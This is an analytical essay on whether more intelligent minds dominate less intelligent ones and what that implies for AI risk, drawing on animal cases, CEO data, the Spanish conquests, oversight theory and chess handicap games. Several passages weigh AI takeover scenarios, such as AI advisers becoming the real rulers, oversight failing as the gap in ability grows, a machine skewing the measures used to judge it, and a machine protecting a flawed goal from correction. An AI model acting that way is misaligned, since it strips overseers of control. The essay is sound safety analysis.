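In a talk published by Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who used a wheelchair, trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat did not want to go, Hawking's much greater intelligence would not help. Albert Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but only by using his strength. Cegłowski thought a new AI would be in a position like Hawking's, because it would be running on a server and would have to persuade people to do things.

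The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answers in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that software with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. It could also trade shares, send email and rent more computers. People are also easier than cats to influence through words alone, because they act on abstract ideas and can be hired or blackmailed.

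This is a good answer to the cat examples, but it makes the machine's power depend on people's cooperation. A bank can freeze the machine's account, and a company can stop renting it computers. Hawking could have hired someone too, but only because he lived in a society that let him. How much a machine could do from a server depends on its access as well as its intelligence.

Cegłowski's last animal example was Australia's "Emu War". In his telling, soldiers with machine guns on fast trucks tried to massacre the emus in the 1930s, and the birds scattered and won. In the real campaign, in 1932, a major and two soldiers took two machine guns to farmland in Western Australia, and they did fail to drive the emus off. The government later paid hunters a bounty instead, which they collected on about 57,000 birds in six months of 1934.

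MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, because it can change its methods. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a way to shrink mosquito populations by releasing males that carry a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons inherit the gene, so the number of females keeps falling.

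The history of the emus supports MIRI's point, but people could keep trying after machine guns failed because the emus had no way to stop them. People who discovered a machine's failed takeover could switch it off, unless it had already spread beyond their reach. Learning from failure helps a machine only if it survives the failure or its successors learn about it.

Animals also often settle conflicts without a winner taking everything. A contributor to the forum thread describes the hawk–dove game, a model from biology in which an animal can either fight for a prize or back down. If winning the prize adds 2 points and losing a fight subtracts 4, the standard version of the model settles with half the animals fighting and half backing down. Fighting is worthwhile only while enough opponents back down. In the version with two drivers heading for a collision, a driver who visibly throws away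 the steering wheel can beat a cleverer one who can still swerve.

This weakens the claim that the more intelligent side always wins, but only when each side can hurt the other. Gorillas can't make any threat that would stop people from building roads, whereas people can threaten to switch off a machine as long as they are still able to do so.

### Can the step from chimpanzee to human happen again?

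Most defenders of the comparison accept that intelligence makes little difference among elephants, moths and leopards. They reply that humans crossed a threshold and that machines might cross another. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding agrees that humans crossed a threshold but argues that it can be crossed only once. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls this a zero-to-one difference. By this argument, a machine could improve human physics, but humans have already taken the step from having no physics to having some.

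He concludes that people would not be as helpless as chimpanzees, which cannot understand what a government is. People can use physics, economics and game theory to reason about minds far more capable than their own.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. Elo ratings measure players' strength. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play, so there may not be much room to surpass the best people.

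The chess figures also support the opposite conclusion. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 718 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games. Carlsen understands chess extremely well and would still lose almost every time, so understanding the general principles an opponent must obey is not enough to beat it. Chess is also a closed game with fixed rules, as Vinding acknowledges, so it is weak evidence about how far ability could exceed the human level in other domains.

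A machine might not need a new zero-to-one step either. People living ten thousand years ago already had language and cumulative technology, but they could not decide whether gorillas would survive. Guns, roads and large farms later gave people that power, though by Vinding's standard these were improvements to something humans already had.

Speed alone could be an improvement of this kind. One contributor to the forum thread imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After a few such days, the sleeper would be overwhelmed by the changes. The sleeper would be as intelligent as anyone else and could read about what had happened, but would always be responding to decisions made weeks earlier.

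Vinding is more persuasive about where improvements come from. Human power grew through many people exchanging ideas and tools, so he doubts that one improved machine would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He says this is no reason to be complacent about AI.

### What machines inherit

The cultural account, which explains human power by shared knowledge instead of individual brains, is consistent with the premise about animals because learning from others is itself a cognitive ability. In the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children copied a demonstrated solution more than eight times as often as chimpanzees did. Access to human knowledge would not enable a chimpanzee to become an engineer. MIRI adds that people never evolved separate talents for building submarines and designing medicines, so both must depend on some fairly general ability.

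Cegłowski objects that this ability achieves little without a civilisation around it. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. He thought people who worry about AI wrongly treat intelligence as a property of single minds.

MIRI answers that a machine could begin with everything people have written down, and that one server farm could run many copies that pass new skills to one another. MIRI gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which comes to 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service has about that many every 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records could draw on the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

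Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. These resemble the abilities that cumulative culture depends on, which are learning, remembering and passing on knowledge.

| Advantage | What a machine could do | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Read one book in several hours |
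| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once | Divide the work among several people |
| Memory | Memorise large parts of the internet | Write things down and look them up |
| Independence from its hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Exact copying | Duplicate itself with all its memories, or restore a backup | Raise and educate a new person over about twenty years |
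| Sharing experience | Send other copies its records, or even the changes that learning made to it | Teach, talk and write |

One argument is that machines' culture could eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people have to put what they know into speech or writing, which others then have to interpret. A machine could instead train one copy of itself as a specialist, run thousands of copies of that specialist while there was work for them, and then pause them without losing anything.

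Genewein and colleagues also mention some drawbacks. Brains may be more energy-efficient in principle. Recordings of someone else's decisions can be a poor way to learn to make one's own, because they may not reveal what caused what. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to form simple, general ideas about the world and each other. Machines that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might never need to. Training on human writing seems to help, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether it helps enough.

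Another reason for caution is that thousands of identical copies of an AI will tend to make the same mistakes, and a trick that fools one may fool them all. Cumulative culture also depends on people trying different things, which identical copies would probably do less. Training the copies differently could restore some variety, but they could then directly share less of what they learned.

Starting with human culture also does not by itself put a machine ahead of people, who have the same books. One contributor to the thread observes that today's computers and software would have been much less useful in 1950, when there was no internet to train on. To get ahead, a machine would have to learn faster, combine knowledge that no single person has, or discover things people do not know. AI systems have already begun to make discoveries in mathematics.

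Some necessary knowledge is not in books. The explorers Burke and Wills, for example, did not know how Aboriginal people prepared nardoo, a fern, to make it safe to eat. To make its own chips, a machine would need skilled workers, or robots as good as they are, along with mines, factories and electricity. Until it had these, it would depend on a civilisation that people run.

### What is left of the premise

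Elephants are more intelligent than moths but do not control them, so the simplest form of the premise, that more intelligent animals control less intelligent ones, is false. The claim that humans dominate because each person is cleverer than a gorilla is somewhat more plausible, since adults probably do have better working memory and reasoning. But it does not explain why people with modern-sized brains had so little effect on other species for so long.

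Humans control the fate of other animals because people can learn from one another well enough to build up knowledge, and because large, cooperating populations did so for many generations. Intelligence is a necessary part of this explanation, but so are population size, time and inherited tools.

This version supports the gorilla comparison in a way the simple version does not, because it partly explains the delay between modern brains and human dominance. Humans had to build up knowledge from almost nothing. Machines already have most of that knowledge and can copy one another in minutes, so they might need far less than 200,000 years. Anyone who cites the delay as a reason not to worry about AI has to explain why machines would have to repeat it.

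But the surviving version of the argument also has stricter conditions. Besides being individually more intelligent than people, machines would have to accumulate knowledge faster than people do and use it together without relying on people who could refuse to help.

People can also often use what machines discover, as they do when an AI finds a flaw in Linux and drafts the repair. Gorillas got nothing from human culture because they could not read books or copy rifles, and the human lead kept growing partly because gorillas had no way to catch up. A contest between two sides that can learn from each other looks more like a contest between human societies.

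## Intelligence and power among people

Critics of the gorilla comparison often argue that if intelligence gave people power over others, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, would rule human societies. But presidents and company chairmen are rarely the most intelligent people in their organizations, and they give orders to people who would outscore them on exams.

The critics are right on both points. But people differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from gorillas, so what holds among people may not hold across a much larger gap.

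### Chief executives and top earners

Sweden has unusually good data on this, because its military used to test the reasoning of nearly every man at age 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives. Military psychologists had also interviewed each man and scored his "noncognitive ability", which includes emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

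The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company, one with assets above about $1.3 billion, compared with the other men.

| Measure | Share of men below the median large-company chief executive |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

About one man in six therefore scored higher on the cognitive test than the typical head of a large company. If such a company employed 10,000 men with an ordinary spread of ability, about 1,700 of them would outscore their boss. Large-company chiefs also scored slightly lower than doctors, lawyers and engineers with the same pay. For every large-company chief, Adams and colleagues counted more than 100 men in lesser management jobs who had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief.

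Intelligence still mattered considerably. Based on the shares that Adams and colleagues report, 69 percent of the large-company chiefs had scored in the top quarter of men on the cognitive test. Men in that quarter were therefore nearly seven times as likely as other men to run a large company. Noncognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and height also helped a little.

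Intelligence can greatly improve a person's chances of gaining power even if most leaders are not brilliant, because brilliant people are rare. Suppose a country has 10 brilliant people and 1,000 fairly able ones, and that a brilliant person has a 20 percent chance of reaching the top and a fairly able one has a 2 percent chance. On average, 2 brilliant people and 20 fairly able ones will reach the top, so most leaders will be only fairly able even though each brilliant person was ten times as likely to succeed.

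Studies disagree about whether test scores keep rising with income among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the same kind of military test. Average scores rose clearly with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly 16 percent of people exceed. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

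According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues suspect that family advantages and early luck explain the plateau. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the simulation behind the luck explanation, in which each success makes the next one more likely and lucky people of moderate skill come to outnumber the most skilled at the top.

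The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in very similar Finnish data. Ability instead rose increasingly fast towards the top, and he called the reason for the difference a mystery. He and two colleagues then examined more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners were about one standard deviation above men with median earnings in ability. Although the shape of the curve differs between the Nordic studies, top earners in all of them were clever on average but not exceptional.

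Income is an imperfect measure of power, since a surgeon may earn more than the minister who sets the hospital's budget. The data on chief executives and members of parliament are more relevant, and they also support the critics, because people of good but unexceptional intelligence routinely direct people cleverer than themselves.

### Why a narrow range of ability hides the effect of a large gap

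Height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When a group varies little in some quality, success within the group depends on other differences, and the quality looks less important than it is.

The men in the Nordic studies were all adult humans who shared a language and had attended similar schools. The Swedish studies also used a scale of only nine points. The highest score covers about the top 4 percent, so a good engineer and the best mathematician in Sweden could both get a nine.

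A simple model shows how much the size of the gap can matter. Suppose a person's power is the sum of intelligence and everything else, such as luck, family, charm and persistence, and that everything else varies three times as much between people as intelligence does. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the more intelligent of two people ends up with more power is

P = Φ(d / 4.24)

Here d is the gap in intelligence, measured in standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. The number 4.24 is 3 × √2, the standard deviation of the difference between two people in everything else. The more intelligent person comes out ahead only 59 percent of the time when the gap is one standard deviation, but 99 percent of the time when it is ten.

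The model supports the gorilla comparison only if each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the last. If the Swedish plateau is real and reflects ability itself, extra intelligence might stop helping well before a gap of ten. No two healthy adults are that far apart, so no study of people can settle this, and a defender of the comparison can't simply extend clever people's advantage to machines.

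In the Finnish and Norwegian data, some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the men with the lowest scores were among the top earners. Ability seems to work partly as an entry requirement, which shuts out people who lack it but doesn't guarantee success to those who have plenty. If machines raise the requirement, people could be shut out too. But low-scoring men had to compete for their positions, whereas people already hold the positions from which they would supervise machines.

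### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Companies and parliaments have rules about who gets to be in charge. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked at what can happen without such rules, using three cases from the early sixteenth century in which small European forces quickly seized control of large parts of the world. He warned that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

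Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, but lost the city to a revolt. He came back and took it in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule.

Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and he too captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, the centre of world trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and his opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did.

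There is no reason to think that the Europeans were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo credits technology first, including steel armour, horses and better ships, but doesn't think it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and gone home. He thinks the Europeans also needed their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

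Readers objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the capital, that it also killed his allies, and that no plague helped Afonso. His reply understates the role of disease in Mexico. The epidemic killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, before Cortés returned to besiege the city.

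Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes. He had never heard of Afonso when he began the essay, and went looking because he expected a third case from the same period. This supports his denial, but there were failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Afonso failed to take the port of Aden in 1513, though Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by that year.

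The conquests support the critics on what causes domination. One group took over another's empire without being more intelligent, so domination alone does not prove superior intelligence. Technology, experience, allies and disease were enough, and some of these also helped people gain power over gorillas.

On the risk of losing control, however, the conquests support the argument's defenders. Cortés defeated the Aztecs even though they had far more people and wealth and were fighting on their own territory. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with the kind of advantage Cortés had could take control without godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He suggests that superior intellect might give a machine the advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. His conclusion about AI depends on that suggestion, which the conquests cannot test because neither side had a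 superior intellect.

The allies' role also bears on the objection that a machine on a server would need people's cooperation. Cortés needed cooperation too, and got it from people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them as well. Kokotajlo therefore imagines a war between two groups of people in which one side's AI advisers end up as the real rulers. People could refuse to help a machine, but they would have to do so more or less together, which the peoples of Mexico did not do with Cortés.

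### How the less expert stay in charge

A car owner who knows nothing about brakes can still hire a mechanic. Economists call the owner, who delegates the task, the principal, and the mechanic, who carries it out, the agent. The agent usually knows things the principal does not, such as whether the brakes need replacing, and the principal may not be able to see how carefully the agent works. If the two want different things, the agent can exploit both kinds of ignorance.

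Principals have three main remedies. They can monitor the agent, reward good work and punish bad work, and dismiss an agent who fails them. None of these requires the principal to know as much as the agent. Suppose the mechanic can make $200 by replacing sound brakes, and that a customer who found out would cost him $3,000 in lost business. If one customer in ten gets a second opinion, cheating costs him $300 on average and is not worth it. If only one in twenty does, it costs him $150 and he comes out ahead. In general, honesty pays when

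p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the agent loses if the principal finds out, and G is the gain from cheating.

A legislature and its central bank have the same relationship on a much larger scale. Legislators delegate control of interest rates partly because elected politicians tend to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, which causes inflation later. Few legislators could do the bank's work, and most could not follow its economic models, but they stay in charge of it by other means.

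Politicians give a central bank a narrow task, such as keeping inflation near 2 percent, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, and its governor has to answer questions from a committee that employs its own economists. Politicians can choose a different governor when the term ends, or change the bank's task by law. New Zealand went further in 1989 with a law that let the government dismiss the governor for missing agreed targets.

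Legislators' control over central bankers is an answer to Hinton's remark that people could not keep control of AI by "outthinking" it. Legislators judge central bankers by results they can see for themselves, without having to outthink them, and the courts and police would enforce a dismissal if a governor refused to leave. The arrangement also depends on the agent having few options, since a governor has no army and can't make copies of himself.

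In an emergency, ancient Rome could delegate nearly full authority, including command of an army, to a dictator for up to six months. According to the traditional account, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, won the war in sixteen days and resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The time limit had worked while dictators cared about their standing among other Romans and could expect to suffer for breaking the rules.

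### Rost's argument that the checks need comparable minds

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks these remedies work only because the two sides have roughly comparable minds. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always taken this for granted because it has always been true. A central banker knows more economics than a legislator, but each can follow the other's reasoning given enough time.

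To test the idea, Rost imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public office, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution defines the office's powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it lapses unless they renew it at regular intervals. He also assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if it were not trying to take over.

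He then assesses the office on six dimensions, each of which he first tries out on an existing institution.

| Dimension | What it requires | Human example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and accept the reasons for decisions | A secret algorithm that advises judges on sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the institution does, demand explanations and impose penalties | Central banks | Fails at present, but technical progress might help |
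| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
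| Institutional resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation since the 2008 crisis | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however engineers built the system, and four of the six failures are structural. Legitimacy fails because citizens could not assess the machine's reasons. He distinguishes this from secrecy. A person could have understood the sentencing algorithm if the company behind it had not refused to reveal how it worked, but people might be unable to follow a superintelligence even if it revealed everything.

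The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. For example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a superintelligence that people could not effectively overrule would dominate them even if it always behaved well.

Subsidiarity fails because, if the machine did its first job well, legislatures would have good reason to keep giving it more. Each of those choices could be democratic, and people would still end up deciding very little. Resilience fails because a single machine is a single point of failure, though several machines that checked one another might solve that problem.

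Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the agent's work for themselves, so all three checks weaken together if the overseers lose that ability. This matters because one weak check does little harm while the others hold. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a committee, and if the committee accepts bad answers, politicians can still overrule it by replacing the governor.

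If three independent checks each miss a serious fault 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same judgement, and that judgement is wrong 20 percent of the time, they will all miss the fault 20 percent of the time, and adding more checks that rely on that judgement would not help.

Rost's classification doesn't quite match this argument, because accountability is one of the three checks that fail together but isn't one of his four structural failures. He leaves it out because better tools for reading a machine's reasoning might repair the separate parts of accountability, though he admits that this choice may understate the problem.

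One objection is that Rost built his conclusion into his premises. He took his standards from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand the reasons for decisions, and applied them to a machine that he defined as beyond their understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for human institutions, so he did not choose standards that everything would fail. He adds that he meant to show how much the theory depends on minds being comparable.

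The second reply is better than the first. Mixed results for human institutions do not show that the result for a superintelligence is uncertain. He also defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to undermine oversight, which makes it nearly true by definition that oversight fails when the gap is radical. This leaves open how large such a gap would have to be.

People can also judge some work without understanding how anyone did it. Patients who know no chemistry can rely on a trial in which a drug cured more people than a placebo. Rost accepts that judging by results is the most promising route, and he suggests limiting the machine to areas where people can do this. But he worries that a superintelligence could influence the very measurements that people use to judge it. This worry is serious for something like economic policy, where the machine's decisions change the whole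 situation, but smaller for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can check.

There is some evidence that oversight weakens before the gap in ability becomes radical. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, found that a weaker overseer is less likely to succeed as the gap grows, and that the rate of decline depends on the task.

### The mother and the infant

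Hinton has proposed relying on the machine's motives instead of checks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he wanted companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025).

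Less intelligent people sometimes control more intelligent ones. Legislatures control central bankers, for example, and ordinary executives direct brilliant engineers, but the gap in those cases is small. A newborn is a better example of a large gap, because it understands nothing of its mother's plans and still gets her out of bed at night.

An infant has some influence over its mother, but this falls well short of control. It can make her come, but it cannot tell whether she is giving it the right medicine, correct her if she isn't, or replace her. It also cannot stop her when she overrules it for its own good, for instance by holding it still for a vaccination.

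Hinton's proposal could therefore succeed and still leave people without control. They might live safely and comfortably under machines that cared about them, as a well-loved baby does, but they would have lost the supremacy and autonomy that Russell's gorilla problem is about. Unlike babies, who grow up and make their own decisions, they might depend on the machines forever. Someone who mainly fears extinction may accept this outcome, but people would lose the control that principal-agent arrangements are meant to preserve.

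An infant's influence over its mother depends entirely on what she wants. Crying works because she already cares about the infant. She cares largely because of evolution, since mothers who ignored their infants left fewer descendants, whereas an AI has no evolutionary history that would lead it to care about people in this way.

Even human mothers do not care for their children unconditionally. In Discover's *Maternal Instincts*, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy points out that raising a child to adulthood takes about 13 million calories, and argues that mothers have always made calculated decisions about when, how and whether to rear an infant. If care gives way when it takes too many resources, people would need to know how much of a machine's resources caring for them would take.

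Other evidence gives more support to Hinton. Discover's *Is Maternal Instinct Backed by Science?* reports that hormones linked to caregiving can also rise in fathers and adoptive parents. A strong urge to protect a child therefore doesn't require giving birth to the child or even being related to them. But adoptive parents have the same kind of brain as other parents, so they are weak evidence that engineers could create the urge in a machine.

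Hinton also argued in 2025 that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. Similarly, a mother offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her child would refuse it, because she could foresee what would happen to the child. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to any goal. A machine that had learned a slightly wrong version of care, such as keeping people safe by never letting them take a risk, would have just as much reason to protect that version from correction.

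By October 2026 Hinton sounded less sure. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, relaying a report by the news agency EFE, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code. Human mothers cannot rewrite their own instincts, so their example provides no evidence about whether the drive would last in such systems.

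## Chess with a handicap: how far skill outweighs resources

In any conflict with a machine, people would start with nearly everything, including the armies, the power stations and the computers it ran on. The Spanish conquests show that a small force can beat a much larger one, but not how much of the result came from skill, because horses, steel and smallpox all contributed. Chess is a simpler case because the gaps in skill and resources can both be measured. Players have numerical ratings, and a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The results of these games show which gap mattered more.

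### The Elo formula

The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so equally rated players each expect 0.5. If the player is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, while the weaker player expects about 0.09. With an 800-point lead, the stronger player's expected score rises to about 0.99.

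The formula can also convert a score into a rating. Someone who scores 91 percent against opponents rated 2000 has a "performance rating" of 2400, meaning they played like someone with that rating. A master is rated about 2200, and a player needs 2500 to earn the grandmaster title. These ratings are on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. The website Lichess has its own scale, on which most amateurs have higher numbers.

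### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, tests how large a handicap an ordinary player needs to beat one of the best chess programs. titotal plays casually and has an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100, while the program, Stockfish 14, has an estimated rating of 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo rating formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

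Chess players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | Games | Result for titotal | Estimated rating with the extra material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | A few | Lost them all | None given |
| Rook | 14% | About 50 | One win and one draw | 2750 |
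| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | Two wins, two losses | 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | 10 | One loss, about 90% wins | 3900 |

The ratings in the last column are calculated from the results and Stockfish's rating. An even score with two extra bishops gives titotal the same rating as Stockfish, and a 90 percent score gives a rating about 380 points higher. The rook estimate looks a little low, since a 2 percent score corresponds to about 2870. None of these figures is precise, because so few games were played.

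Playing with an extra queen, titotal planned to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. Exchanging all the knights and bishops changes the material from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, which increases the lead from 30 percent to 50 percent. It also leaves the computer with fewer pieces to set traps with.

An extra rook helped far less than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less. titotal explains that a rook starts in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game, so the two sides were in effect even during the opening. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually erased most of its opponent's lead.

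Extra pieces are also worth more to players who know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, one title below grandmaster. It was worth about 600 points when Kaufman played his own students, and perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident.

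titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. "I can beat Stockfish. All I need is an extra queen," titotal replied. On this view, some disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and people might be able to keep a rogue machine at such a disadvantage.

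### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. This works very well in an even game, but poorly for coming back from a queen down against an amateur.

Suppose the engine can either set a trap or play a quiet move with an expected score of 0.1. The trap's expected score is 0.6 if the opponent misses it and 0.05 if the opponent sees it. An engine that assumes perfect replies scores the trap at 0.05 and plays the quiet move. But if 70 percent of players at this level would miss the trap, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, more than four times that of the quiet move.

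Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free engine, built versions that take human error into account. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and later trained new networks for handicap play. Kaufman describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, as does a fellow developer. An ordinary Leela network starts a piece down and plays against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns strong handicap play for one side and human play, including typical mistakes, for the other. Each new network needed 100,000 to 500,000 such games.

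Ordinary networks also had little experience of starting without pieces, a second problem that training fixed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when a bishop was missing, the old networks seemed to evaluate the position as if it were still there, and overlooked the weak pawns that the bishop would have guarded.

The engine's search also had to change. Leela chooses a move by searching many possible continuations. An ordinary search starts with the opponent's most natural-looking replies, then focuses increasingly on whichever reply proves strongest. Given enough time, it finds the answer to each trap it could set, so it stops setting them.

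*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by freezing the opponent's side of the search after a fixed number of tries. If 70 percent of the early tries went to a tempting mistake, about 70 percent of the later ones will too, while the engine keeps looking for better moves of its own. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the frozen opponent |
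|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made the ordinary search worse at this task, because it was planning for an opponent unlike the one it faced. Joshi reports that the new method added about 150 rating points in online games against people.

Besides setting traps, the handicap engines also benefit from avoiding even exchanges. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says this is good strategy against any opponent for the side with less material, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal's plan applies the same principle to the side with more material, which gains from even exchanges.

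### Results against masters and grandmasters

Before Leela's specialised networks, the best result for an engine starting without a knight against grandmasters in slower games was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela's first specialised network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. Lenderman had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move.

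The table gives some later results. The human's score counts each draw as half a point, and the time limit listed is for the human, since Leela usually moves within a few seconds.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent and approximate rating | Time per game + per move | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2800 | 3 min + 2 s | 12.5% of 16 games |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 2480 | 10 min + 3 s | 10% of 77 games |
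| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2800 | 3 min + 2 s | 32% of 14 games |
| Rook | World top-50 grandmasters, 2714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 25% of 59 games |
| Rook | Joel Benjamin, 2480 | 10 min + 3 s | 28% |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 29% of 31 games |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 | 3 min + 1 s | 59% of 34 games |
| Queen | Joel Benjamin, 2480 | 10 min + 3 s | 94% |

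Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did better than most against Leela at knight odds. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 earlier games, without a win. Benjamin, a former US champion, had played hundreds of practice games against Leela. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) shows how sharply his results improved with a larger handicap. At the same time limit, he won one game in 77 with an extra knight but scored 94 percent with an extra queen.

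Time matters nearly as much as material. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version, playing without one of its knights, won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none at one minute per game plus a second per move. People did better in longer games, since extra time helps the weaker player more.

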